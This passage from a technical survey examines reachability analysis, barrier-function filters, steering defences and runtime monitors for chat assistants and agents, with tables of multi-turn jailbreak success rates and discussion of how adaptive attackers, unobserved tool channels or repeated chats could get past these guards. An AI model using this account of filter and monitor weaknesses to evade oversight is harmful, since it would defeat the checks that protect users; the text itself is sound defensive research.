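where $g$ is the safety margin, $u$ is the controller's action and $d$ is a disturbance that makes things as bad as it can. To approximate the solution, engineers train two networks against each other, one choosing $u$ and the other $d$. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) extends this to systems whose dynamics are themselves learned. There the opponent distorts the learned model's predictions, within limits calibrated from data.

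A dialogue version would have to choose those limits. Suppose the predicted value of the next state is 0.3 and past errors never exceeded 0.2. The state counts as safe because the worst corrected value is still 0.1. But the 0.2 limit reflects only the messages in the calibration data, and an attacker looks for messages with unusually large errors. If one such message makes the prediction 0.4 too high, the true value is −0.1 and the state is unsafe.

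### Tests against adaptive attackers

Hu and colleagues tested one attack that used the barrier function. At each turn, the attacker generated three versions of a Crescendo message and sent the one with the highest $h$. With the filter at $\eta=0$, the success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo rose from 43.0% to 43.5%, or one more goal out of 200.

The result is less reassuring than it appears because the filter blocks messages with a high $h$, so this attacker was choosing the versions most likely to be blocked. An attacker trying to get past the filter would need messages with a low $h$ that the model still answers harmfully. The paper acknowledges that stronger attacks could get past the filter.

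In an outside test with a wider range of attacks, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026, *TRACE*) ran seven multi-turn attacks against Llama-3.1-8B on 120 harmful goals, with the filter at $\eta=0$. They also calculated how much effort the attacker needed per success, compared with attacking the unprotected model.

| Attack | No filter | With barrier filter | Effort per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | 90.8% | 85.8% | 1.2 times |
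| Crescendo | 74.2% | 60.0% | 1.5 times |
| ActorAttack | 45.0% | 7.5% | 6.5 times |
| Chain of Attack | 98.3% | 87.4% | 1.1 times |
| ICON | 86.7% | 7.5% | 31.3 times |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 80.8% | 74.2% | 1.2 times |
| AMA | 48.3% | 31.7% | 1.7 times |
| Average | 74.9% | 50.6% | |

The filter nearly eliminates two of the attacks and barely affects three others. It reduces Crescendo's rate by about a fifth. Hu and colleagues found a similar relative reduction at the same setting, from 45.0% to 36.0% on Llama-3-8B, although the two teams' absolute rates are far apart.

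Miah and colleagues compared the filter with their own defence, which trains the model to write out its reasoning about the whole conversation before it answers. Their defence has no supporting theorem, but the same seven attacks had an average success rate of 14.5% against it. Its training data included five of those attacks. The other two, Foot-In-The-Door and AMA, had success rates of 20.0% and 19.2%, well below their rates against the barrier filter.

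Most of these attacks react to the model's replies, but they were not designed to defeat this filter. Tran and colleagues ran a more demanding test on BarrierSteer, using a single-turn attack that optimises its prompts against the defended model.

| Model | Adaptive attack, no defence | Adaptive attack, BarrierSteer | Nine fixed attacks, BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 53.0% | 0.0% |
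| Ministral-8B | 74.0% | 19.6% | 0.8% |
| Llama2-7B | 72.0% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 62.0% | 24.8% | 0.7% |

The fixed-attack results do not show the differences between the models. Gemma has the best score in the last column and the worst under the adaptive attack, where its result also varied widely between training runs (standard deviation 23 points). For Llama2-7B, a much simpler defence, a prompt reminding the model to follow its safety policies, did almost as well as BarrierSteer against the adaptive attack. It reduced the attack's success rate to 2.0%, but the model then refused 68.0% of harmless test questions, compared with 43.4% under BarrierSteer.

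Stronger steering defends better against the adaptive attack but makes the model less useful. On Qwen2-1.5B, raising $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.1 halved the attack's success rate to 12.7% but doubled refusals of harmless questions to 60.1%. At $\alpha=1$, the attack succeeded 2.7% of the time, but refusals reached 76.9% and the MMLU score fell from 55.7 to 37.8. Even at the default setting, Qwen's score on a set of school mathematics problems dropped from 24.9% to 13.0%, although the paper describes the model's usefulness as preserved.

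### Correcting an action instead of blocking it

All the filters so far protect against unsafe text, and the turn-level one does so by refusing. *From Refusal to Recovery*, by Pandya and colleagues, trains a filter called ReGuard that replaces an agent's dangerous action with a safer one. It is for agents that can't rely on refusing, such as one that steers a car or manages a shopping cart.

Here the agent is the mover. The value is the best safety margin that any policy of the agent can maintain:

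$$V(z)=\max_{\pi}\ \min_{t\ge0}\ \ell(s_t),$$

where $z$ summarises what the agent has observed and $s_t$ is the real state of the world. The margin measures outcomes instead of words. For the car it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and for the shopping agent it is the budget minus the total in the cart.

The network learns a value $Q(z,a)$ for each action $a$, which is the margin the agent can keep if it takes $a$ now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. If $Q$ is positive, the filter lets the agent's action through. Otherwise it substitutes the action with the highest $Q$. The same training therefore lets the filter both detect unsafe actions and replace them, without access to the agent's parameters.

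A monitor has to trigger early enough for the backup policy to correct course. Pandya and colleagues also trained a monitor to recognise actions that cause a crash on the very next step, and combined it with a separate driving policy. That policy reached the goal safely in 81.9% of runs when it drove all the time, but it hardly helped as a backup for this monitor, because it is often too late to steer away when the next step would cause a crash. The backup has to take over when the car is about to leave the viability kernel, but this monitor only recognises the failure set.

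In the driving experiment, the model read a text description of the car's position and surroundings and chose a steering command.

| Driver | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with access to the exact position | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard, text only | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Training on consequences let a small model match a much larger one in the shopping task. ReGuard, a fine-tuned model with one billion parameters, kept the cart within a $50 budget from seven of eight starting positions, as did GPT-4o. Without the fine-tuning, the same small model did so from five.

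A third experiment is closer to a conversation. ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a simulated human driver, played by another language model, and could influence the car only through that advice. The driver's success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, or from 26.4% to 41.6% when the driver followed only advice that sounded urgent. The researchers supplied the right manoeuvre in the prompt, so the experiment tested whether ReGuard could word the advice in a way the driver would follow.

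The value function guarantees less than its definition suggests. ReGuard's monitor overestimated how well its recovery policy could save the car, and approved 44% of the actions from which that policy then failed. The recursion also averages over possible outcomes. If an action leads to a value of 1 nine times in ten and −1 otherwise, the average is 0.8, so the filter approves it despite a 10% chance of failure.

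Pandya and colleagues do not model an adversary. Covering a user who tries to cause the failure would require replacing the average over next observations with a minimum over the user's messages. Training would also need a simulator that reliably detects harm. A driving simulator can detect a collision, but one for a chat assistant would need a realistic attacker and a trustworthy judge.

### Estimating the time to the boundary

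The last proposal monitors an agent's record of behaviour rather than the model's activations. In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) use Aubin's viability theory to design RiskGate, a supervisor for agents that carry out tasks such as payments. They argue that an agent can stay within its formal permissions and still drift into unsafe behaviour, so the supervisor should measure how far the agent is from the edge of a viable region.

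RiskGate tracks three margins. The first shrinks when the agent's mix of transactions or tool calls departs from its usual pattern, the second when it treats groups of customers differently, and the third when the supervisor's own settings become unstable. Each margin $d_i$ is 1 at best, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The viability index is a weighted average, with each margin cut off at −1:

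$$VI=0.5\,d_1+0.3\,d_2+0.2\,d_3.$$

To estimate the time left, the supervisor fits a straight line to the last 50 values of the index. If the line has a negative slope $b$, the index should reach zero after

$$t^*=-\frac{VI}{b}.$$

An index of 0.6 that falls by 0.017 per second, for example, gives about 35 seconds.

The paper's own inequality implies that the estimated time can be later than the true one, although the paper calls the estimate conservative. The agent leaves the viable region as soon as any one margin reaches zero, but the index can stay positive because the other margins offset it. Suppose the first two margins are steady at 0.8, and the third starts at 0.2 and falls by 0.02 per step. The third margin reaches zero after ten steps. The index starts at 0.68 and falls by 0.004 per step, so the estimate is 170 steps. The index would never actually reach zero, because the third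 margin's contribution stops falling once that margin reaches −1, and the index then stays at 0.44.

Marín and Chaudhary know that the index can miss failures of a single constraint, and RiskGate also checks each margin separately. That check would raise a warning immediately in this example. But the estimate of time left, which is meant to make the system predictive, is unreliable when a single constraint fails. Linear extrapolation also overestimates the time left when the decline accelerates, and the paper proposes a test for curvature to detect this.

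The index doesn't detect harm that results from a combination of individually harmless steps. In the paper's worked example, an agent makes a series of transfers that each look normal but together amount to fraud. The index stays well above zero throughout, and a separate component that looks for known patterns blocks the last transfer. A sequence that matches no known pattern would get past both the index and this component.

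In this framework, only the supervisor makes moves. It can tighten its thresholds, keep them as they are or stop the agent, but it can never loosen them, so an attacker can't trick it into doing so. The paper proves that the supervisor always has a permitted move and that the viability kernel is not empty. Both results follow from counting a stopped agent as viable, just as a chat assistant that may always refuse has every safe state in its discriminating kernel. Marín and Chaudhary call the theorem "deliberately weak". To keep a *running* agent inside the viable region, the supervisor would have to tighten its thresholds fast enough to counteract the agent's drift, and they have not yet tested whether it can.

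## Whether the methods can scale to deployed assistants

Reachability analysis of a deployed assistant could fail for several reasons, each with a different remedy. There may be no algorithm that answers the question, the algorithm may take too long to be practical, or the assistant may change before the calculation finishes.

### What an algorithm can decide

A language model can read at most a fixed number of tokens at a time, called its context window. With a vocabulary of $T$ tokens and a window of $K$ tokens, about $T^K$ different texts fit. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) counts a language model's states this way, and *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) also describes text generation as a Markov chain with finitely many states. Elimination needs at most as many rounds as there are states. So if a chat keeps only what fits in the window, and a program can judge each reply,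 a computer could in principle work out exactly which texts let a user force an unsafe answer. If replies are random, it could still calculate the highest probability of reaching an unsafe answer within $N$ turns in a finite number of steps.

This argument fails if the system can store unlimited text. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, prove that a language model can then carry out any computation. They start from a system of 1,857 rewriting rules that can simulate any computer. Each rule reads two symbols at the beginning of a text and adds one or two at the end. They found a system prompt (instructions placed before the user's text) that made a Llama 4 model apply every rule correctly. A simple outer program moves the window along the text and appends each output.

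No algorithm can decide for every computer program whether it will eventually stop, so no algorithm can decide for every starting text whether this extended system will ever produce a particular output. This result applies only if the text can outgrow the context window. While the text still fits, the procedure is the same as ordinary text generation, so a bounded chat remains finite.

The model in this construction executes one rule at a time, and whoever writes the starting text supplies the program, so the result does not show that a chat user can get any harmful answer. It is more relevant to agents that run unattended and save their work to files, since their stored text has no fixed limit.

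### When a perfect guard exists

Even when a conversation is finite, someone has to define the unsafe set. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (November 2026) ask when a program can block every forbidden output and let every permitted one through. They prove that if the model can produce every finite string, such a program exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden.

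If an algorithm can decide whether a string is forbidden, the guard can run it. Conversely, anyone with a perfect guard can decide whether a given string is forbidden. A search through all prompts and random seeds will eventually find a combination that produces the string, and they can then check the guard's verdict on that output.

An algorithm can check any output for banned phrases, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it would ever perform a harmful action when run. Every guard meant to block such programs therefore misjudges infinitely many outputs.

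A deployed chat model doesn't meet the theorem's assumption, because its replies have a maximum length. It has only finitely many possible outputs, so a perfect guard exists in principle, even if it is just an enormous list of forbidden texts. But if the rule is undecidable, no general procedure can produce the right guard for every length limit.

The theorem also concerns the number of mistakes, not how often they occur. Amer and colleagues show that, for any distribution of outputs, a guard can block everything forbidden while wrongly blocking an arbitrarily small share of outputs. It lets through only the permitted texts on a long but finite list of likely outputs.

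Low average error doesn't protect against an adversary, though. If adversaries make a share $\alpha$ of all requests, get a forbidden output past the guard with probability $\sigma$, and cause damage of at least $\lambda$ with each success, then the expected damage per request is at least $\alpha\sigma\lambda$. With one adversary in 10,000 requests, a 50% success rate and damage of €1 million, that is €50 per request, even if the guard never makes a mistake with ordinary users.

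Amer and colleagues recommend that a rule defined by meaning or effect should specify a tolerated error rate, a distribution of use and an adversary. Defining a probabilistic backward reachable set requires much the same information. Their theorem classifies single outputs, so it doesn't cover harm that results when a user combines several harmless answers.

### Finding a prompt and ruling one out

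A finite problem can still take too long to solve. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show that deciding whether some prompt makes a given transformer produce a given answer is NP-complete when the prompt's length is limited to a polynomial in the length of the answer. This holds even with a single question and answer and a model that always picks the most likely token. A computer can check a proposed prompt quickly, but no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

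The proof starts from a logic puzzle about finding true or false values that satisfy a list of conditions. It constructs a transformer for which a working prompt exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Developers don't build chat models from logic puzzles, so the theorem doesn't imply that attacks on real models are hard. The search in *What's the Magic Word?* often needed only a few tokens. Attackers also have an easier task than the theorem describes, because they rarely need one exact answer.

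The result is a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers, because an attacker needs only one working prompt, while a defender who wants to certify that an answer is unreachable has to rule out every prompt. A working prompt is a short proof that an answer is reachable, and anyone can check it by running the model. No known method gives a comparably short proof of unreachability for every transformer.

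In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied a similar question for encoders, transformers that developers often use to classify text. They asked whether there is any input that a given encoder accepts. For a safety classifier, this means asking whether any text gets past it. No algorithm can decide this for the idealised encoders common in theoretical work. With fixed-width arithmetic, as on a real computer, the problem is decidable in some practical settings, but some versions are NEXPTIME-hard, so the time needed grows faster than any polynomial.

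These are all worst-case results about families of networks. A developer has to analyse only one network, which could be much easier, but the theorems give no reason to expect that it is.

### The size of the search

A grid over the neural barrier function's 768-dimensional dialogue state would have too many cells to process. Even two points per dimension would give about $10^{231}$ cells. A computer that had processed $10^{18}$ cells per second since the Big Bang would by now have finished about $10^{35}$, enough for a grid with ten points in each of 35 dimensions.

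The user's choices are just as numerous. A 20-token message over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows

$$(10^5)^{20}=10^{100}$$

possibilities per turn, and five turns allow $10^{500}$. Most of these messages are gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* estimates the number of plausible texts of $K$ tokens as roughly $T\,b^{K-1}$, where $b$ is the number of tokens that could sensibly come next. If $b$ is 10, there are about $10^{24}$ plausible messages per turn and $10^{120}$ plausible sequences of five. That is an enormous reduction, but no computer could go through them all.

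The number of turns matters less than these figures suggest. The recursion for $V$ doesn't follow every sequence of messages, because it merges all the conversations that reach the same state. With $|S|$ states, $|U|$ messages and $N$ turns, it checks

$$N\times|S|\times|U|$$

transitions instead of $|U|^N$ sequences. For 100 states, 1,000 kinds of message and ten turns, that is a million checks instead of $10^{30}$. A long conversation is therefore manageable if the analyst can describe it with few states and few kinds of message.

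Testing the assistant from outside cannot replace such a description. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out that a black-box verifier may need as many queries as there are possible inputs, since the last untested input could be the one that fails. They conclude that practical verification needs a structured set of inputs, such as one defined by a formal grammar, so that one calculation can cover many inputs.

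### How far reachability has scaled in robotics

Robotics has had the same problem with grids for decades, and its solutions show the trade-offs of each increase in size. The strongest guarantees come from grids that account for their own errors. Tabbara and colleagues assume a known constant $L$ such that two states at distance $r$ are at most $Lr$ apart one step later. If a cell has radius 0.1 and $L$ is 2, every state in the cell ends up within 0.2 of where the cell's centre goes. Calculating where the centre goes therefore bounds the whole cell, and the bounds are correct however coarse the grid is. Ordinary grid solvers become exact only as the spacing shrinks to zero, so at any actual spacing they can misclassify a state.

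DeepReach replaces the grid with a neural network trained to satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi equation at randomly chosen states and times. According to *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026), the computation required then depends mainly on the complexity of the value function rather than the number of dimensions. But the network satisfies the equation only approximately, so it can label an unsafe state safe. *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (2026) describes DeepReach's training as slow and often inaccurate when the task combines reaching a target with avoiding failure.

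*ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) trains the network to err on the safe side. In every setting tested, it labelled fewer unsafe states as safe than DeepReach or MADR did. The paper also proves that if the remaining error in the equation is at most $\delta$ at *every* state and time, then treating all states with a value up to $\delta T$ as unsafe covers every truly unsafe state, where $T$ is the horizon. However, a finite sample can only estimate $\delta$, so nobody has established the bound this guarantee requires.

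*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) covers the largest systems. One benchmark has 80 dimensions, and a filter for a small racing car takes a 128-by-128-pixel map image as input. In 50 simulated trials at moderate disturbance, the car had no collisions with the filter but crashed in about half the trials without it.

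The problems were easier than their dimensions suggest. The 80-dimensional system splits into simpler parts, so the researchers could compare the network with the exact solution. The racing car's image has 16,384 pixels, but the car has only two controls, acceleration and steering rate.

The method also assumes that each control has a limited range and affects the motion linearly. Under these conditions, the best safety action in continuous time sets every control to one end of its range, so the program needs to compare only two settings per control. A message has no maximum or minimum setting, so finding the worst message still requires a search.

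Feng and colleagues provide a statistical check, rather than a proof, that at most 1% of the states in a certified region lead to failure. The check is still useful. On a quadrotor task, a reinforcement-learning baseline labelled 67.7% of the tested states safe, although its controller failed from all of them. The new method labelled 3.73% safe, and the statistical check confirmed a region covering 3.65%. A 1% failure rate may be acceptable if the starting state is random, but an adversary would search for the states that lead to failure.

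Latent safety filters are the closest robotic counterpart to the methods that work on embeddings of a dialogue. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) used a world model, a network that learns to predict what a robot will observe next. In one experiment, the model represented the scene with 544 numbers. They considered an exact solution intractable, so they trained an approximate value function on the world model's predictions. The filter reduced the failures of an imitation-trained controller by 63.6%. In one task, it helped keep a real robot arm from spilling an open bag of sweets, a failure that would be very hard to define by hand.

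| Method | Largest system | What remains of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with error bounds | 5 dimensions | Correct bounds for every state, at any grid spacing |
| DeepReach | 10 dimensions | None unless the error vanishes everywhere |
| ConDR | 13 dimensions | Holds if the assumed limit on the error holds everywhere |
| Feng and colleagues | 80 dimensions, or a 16,384-pixel image | At most 1% of states in the certified region fail, with high confidence |
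| Latent safety filter | 544-number description | Relative to the training data, even with perfect training |

The last row includes a new kind of error. Classical reachability assumes that the analyst knows the dynamics, but *When World Models Lie* (2026) notes that mistakes in a learned world model can carry over into the safety value. Even an exact solution to the recursion can then be wrong for the real robot. The neural barrier function for dialogues was trained on GPT-3.5-turbo, so it has the same problem when it is used to protect another model.

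*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) proposes a way to measure what a compressed description loses. The method divides recorded steps into groups with similar descriptions and actions, then calculates the share of safe steps whose group also contains an unsafe one. If 30 of 200 safe steps share a group with an unsafe step, a filter that makes one decision per group must refuse at least those 30, or 15%, to stop every recorded failure.

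Researchers could apply this count to recorded conversations and compare candidate states before training any filter. For example, a state that leaves out the model's replies would group conversations in which the model refused with those in which it complied.

Mootz and colleagues also set their filter's threshold so that the filter accepts an unsafe action with at most a chosen probability. For a 1% limit, they need at least 99 unsafe examples that were not used to train the filter. The guarantee holds only if new unsafe actions statistically resemble those examples, and an attacker can easily violate this condition by inventing a new approach.

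### Verifying the network itself

Another possibility is to prove properties of the language model's own calculations. Tools for verifying neural networks do this by passing ranges of inputs through the network, layer by layer, but the ranges tend to become too wide. For example, if $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie between −1 and 1, then $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ each lie between −2 and 2. A tool that doesn't track how these two numbers are related computes that their sum lies between −4 and 4, but the sum is $2x_1$, which lies between −2 and 2. If each of 32 layers doubled the width like this, the final range would be about four billion times too wide.

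More careful methods keep track of such relationships but need much more memory. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) splits the work between two graphics processors. One approach halved the peak memory on each processor for a network with about a billion weights in a single hidden layer, but it became imprecise on deeper networks, where it used the simple ranges for some layers. On a small six-layer network, its bounds were off by about 750 or more. Another approach reduced peak memory by 34–39% without changing the bounds.

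With the second approach, the researchers completed a proof for an image classifier. Proofs in this field typically show that the classification stays the same for every image within a small distance of a given one. A deployed language model has many more layers and weights, and safety in a dialogue is a much more complicated property to prove.

Even with unlimited memory, we would lack a suitable set of inputs. A small range around a pixel's brightness contains the relevant images, but a small range around a word's vector may contain no other word, or one that reverses the sentence's meaning. Agarwal and colleagues object similarly to bounds on how much a small input change can affect a transformer's output, because these bounds depend on distances between vectors rather than strings of text and become looser with each layer. A grid over embeddings therefore lacks the useful constant $L$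 that made the five-dimensional robot calculations reliable.

Agarwal and colleagues instead try to convert the transformer into a weighted automaton, a finite set of states with a number attached to each transition. Standard algorithms can compare and check automata. So far the conversion covers a simplified one-layer transformer, and it requires a table of the model's outputs for all pairs of short strings. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and strings of up to two tokens, the table would have about $10^{20}$ entries. The idea is more promising for systems with a small set of symbols than for free text.

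### Longer conversations, memory and tools

Approximation errors build up over long conversations, even though the analysis doesn't have to follow every sequence of messages. If a learned model introduces an error of at most $\delta$ into the value at each turn, the error after $N$ turns can be as large as $N\delta$. With an error of 0.01 per turn and a horizon of 50 turns, the analyst has to subtract 0.5 from every value, so a conversation with a computed margin of 0.3 no longer counts as safe. Probability bounds also decay over many turns, which adds to this loss.

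If an assistant's memory holds $m$ notes that can each be present or absent, the number of states grows by a factor of up to $2^m$, or about a million for 20 notes. The analysis must start from every combination of notes a user could have created in earlier chats, instead of one blank transcript.

Tools add more state and more participants. An agent's next action may depend on text that someone other than the user put in a file, an inbox or a web page. The analyst has to treat that person as another opponent with their own set of possible messages.

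However, tools also give the defender an advantage. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a rule about actions perfectly if it observes every action, can stop each one, and has an algorithm that decides which sequences of actions break the rule. Suppose an agent must not transfer more than €1,000 a day. The monitor blocks any transfer that would exceed the limit, and the only state it needs is the day's running total. It doesn't need to interpret the conversation, and no sequence of messages can change how it applies the rule.

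The monitor has no such advantage when the harm is the text itself, because it then has to classify that text. It also has to observe all of the agent's actions. If the agent can make payments through a second service that the monitor doesn't observe, the €1,000 limit no longer holds.

### When the assistant changes

A certificate applies to one transition rule. If the developer retrains the model, edits the system prompt or changes a classifier, the certificate no longer applies to the deployed system. Such changes can reduce safety. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted three attacks less well than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe weight updates as the slowest form of feedback in an AI system. On that view, reachability analysis of a chat treats the weights as constant, although they change over months.

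A certificate could survive a sufficiently small change. Suppose it states that no user can get an unsafe answer within $N$ turns with probability above $q$. Suppose also that, from every state and after every message, the update changes the probability of any set of next states by at most $\varepsilon$. Each turn can then add at most $\varepsilon$ to the risk, so the new limit is

$$q+N\varepsilon.$$

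With $q=2\%$, ten turns and $\varepsilon=0.5\%$, the certificate weakens from 2% to 7%.

Measuring $\varepsilon$ is difficult. An update usually changes the wording of replies so much that comparing exact transcripts would give a value near 1. The comparison has to use broader states, such as "refused" and "gave general information", and those states must be enough to predict what happens next. The limit must also hold for every message, so ordinary before-and-after tests can't establish it.

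Similarly, ConDR's certificate tolerates errors in the assumed dynamics up to a margin the engineer chooses in advance, provided that the training reaches its target everywhere. A larger margin covers larger changes but makes the filter treat more safe states as unsafe.

Some updates need no new analysis. For example, adding a classifier that can only end conversations can't make any new unsafe answers reachable, because each conversation either proceeds as it could have before or stops earlier. A classifier that inserts a refusal and lets the conversation continue may need new analysis, because the refusal creates transcripts that the original analysis may not have covered.

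The rules can change as well as the model, and then the unsafe set is out of date. Tabbara and colleagues train one robot safety filter that takes the rule as a written instruction, so a new rule doesn't require a new filter. The filter reduced violations but transferred only partially to rules it wasn't trained on. A developer could therefore apply a new rule immediately but would still have to test whether the filter enforces it.

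### Assistants that are easier to analyse

The strongest point in favour of scaling reachability analysis is that an analyst can classify replies as safe or unsafe without predicting their wording. The sample sizes discussed earlier also don't depend on the size of the model.

The state can also be coarse if the abstraction is cautious. If the analyst groups transcripts into 100 abstract states, the model must include a transition from one group to another whenever *any* transcript in the first group and *any* permitted message could cause it. If the user still can't reach the unsafe group in the model, the real conversation is safe too. The calculation takes a fraction of a second. It is harder to show that a missing transition is impossible, because its absence from a sample doesn't prove that it can't occur.

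In a narrow application, the developer can make this manageable. Suppose a travel company's assistant lets users choose from 12 buttons instead of typing. For each reply, a program starts a fresh model run with a prompt that contains only the user's last three choices. There are then

$$12+12^2+12^3=1{,}884$$

possible prompts, including those from the first two turns. If the company runs each prompt 10,532 times and sees no unsafe reply, it can conclude with 95% confidence that every prompt has a failure probability below 0.1%. That takes about 20 million runs. Over ten turns, no user can then get an unsafe reply with a probability above 1%, whatever buttons they press.

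This guarantee holds against an adversary, even though it comes entirely from sampling, because the company has tested every input the adversary can choose. It still depends on a reliable judge, and it applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Adding even one free-text box would also invalidate it, because there would again be too many possible prompts to test.

For an ordinary chat assistant, shorter histories help less, because even a window of 1,000 tokens allows about $10^{5000}$ texts. A short window prevents the model from reacting to old messages, unless the user or the model repeats their content. But a user can paste a long conversation into a single message, so the developer would also have to limit message length. Honest users would have to keep repeating themselves.

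A monitor that reads the full transcript and can block any reply spares the developer from calculating which messages lead to an unsafe reply, although it doesn't make the state smaller. The developer can then concentrate on verifying a classifier, which may be much smaller than the chat model but still has to be right about every possible transcript.

Ending the chat after a refusal removes the user's opportunity to retry from the same point. In the toy conversation with chance, the user succeeded 9% of the time when the first failure was final, compared with 77% with retries. The benefit largely disappears if the user can simply open another chat. With ten separate chats, the probability is

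$$1-0.91^{10}\approx 61\%.$$

To keep the total below 20%, the service would have to stop the user after two chats, which requires recognising them when they return.
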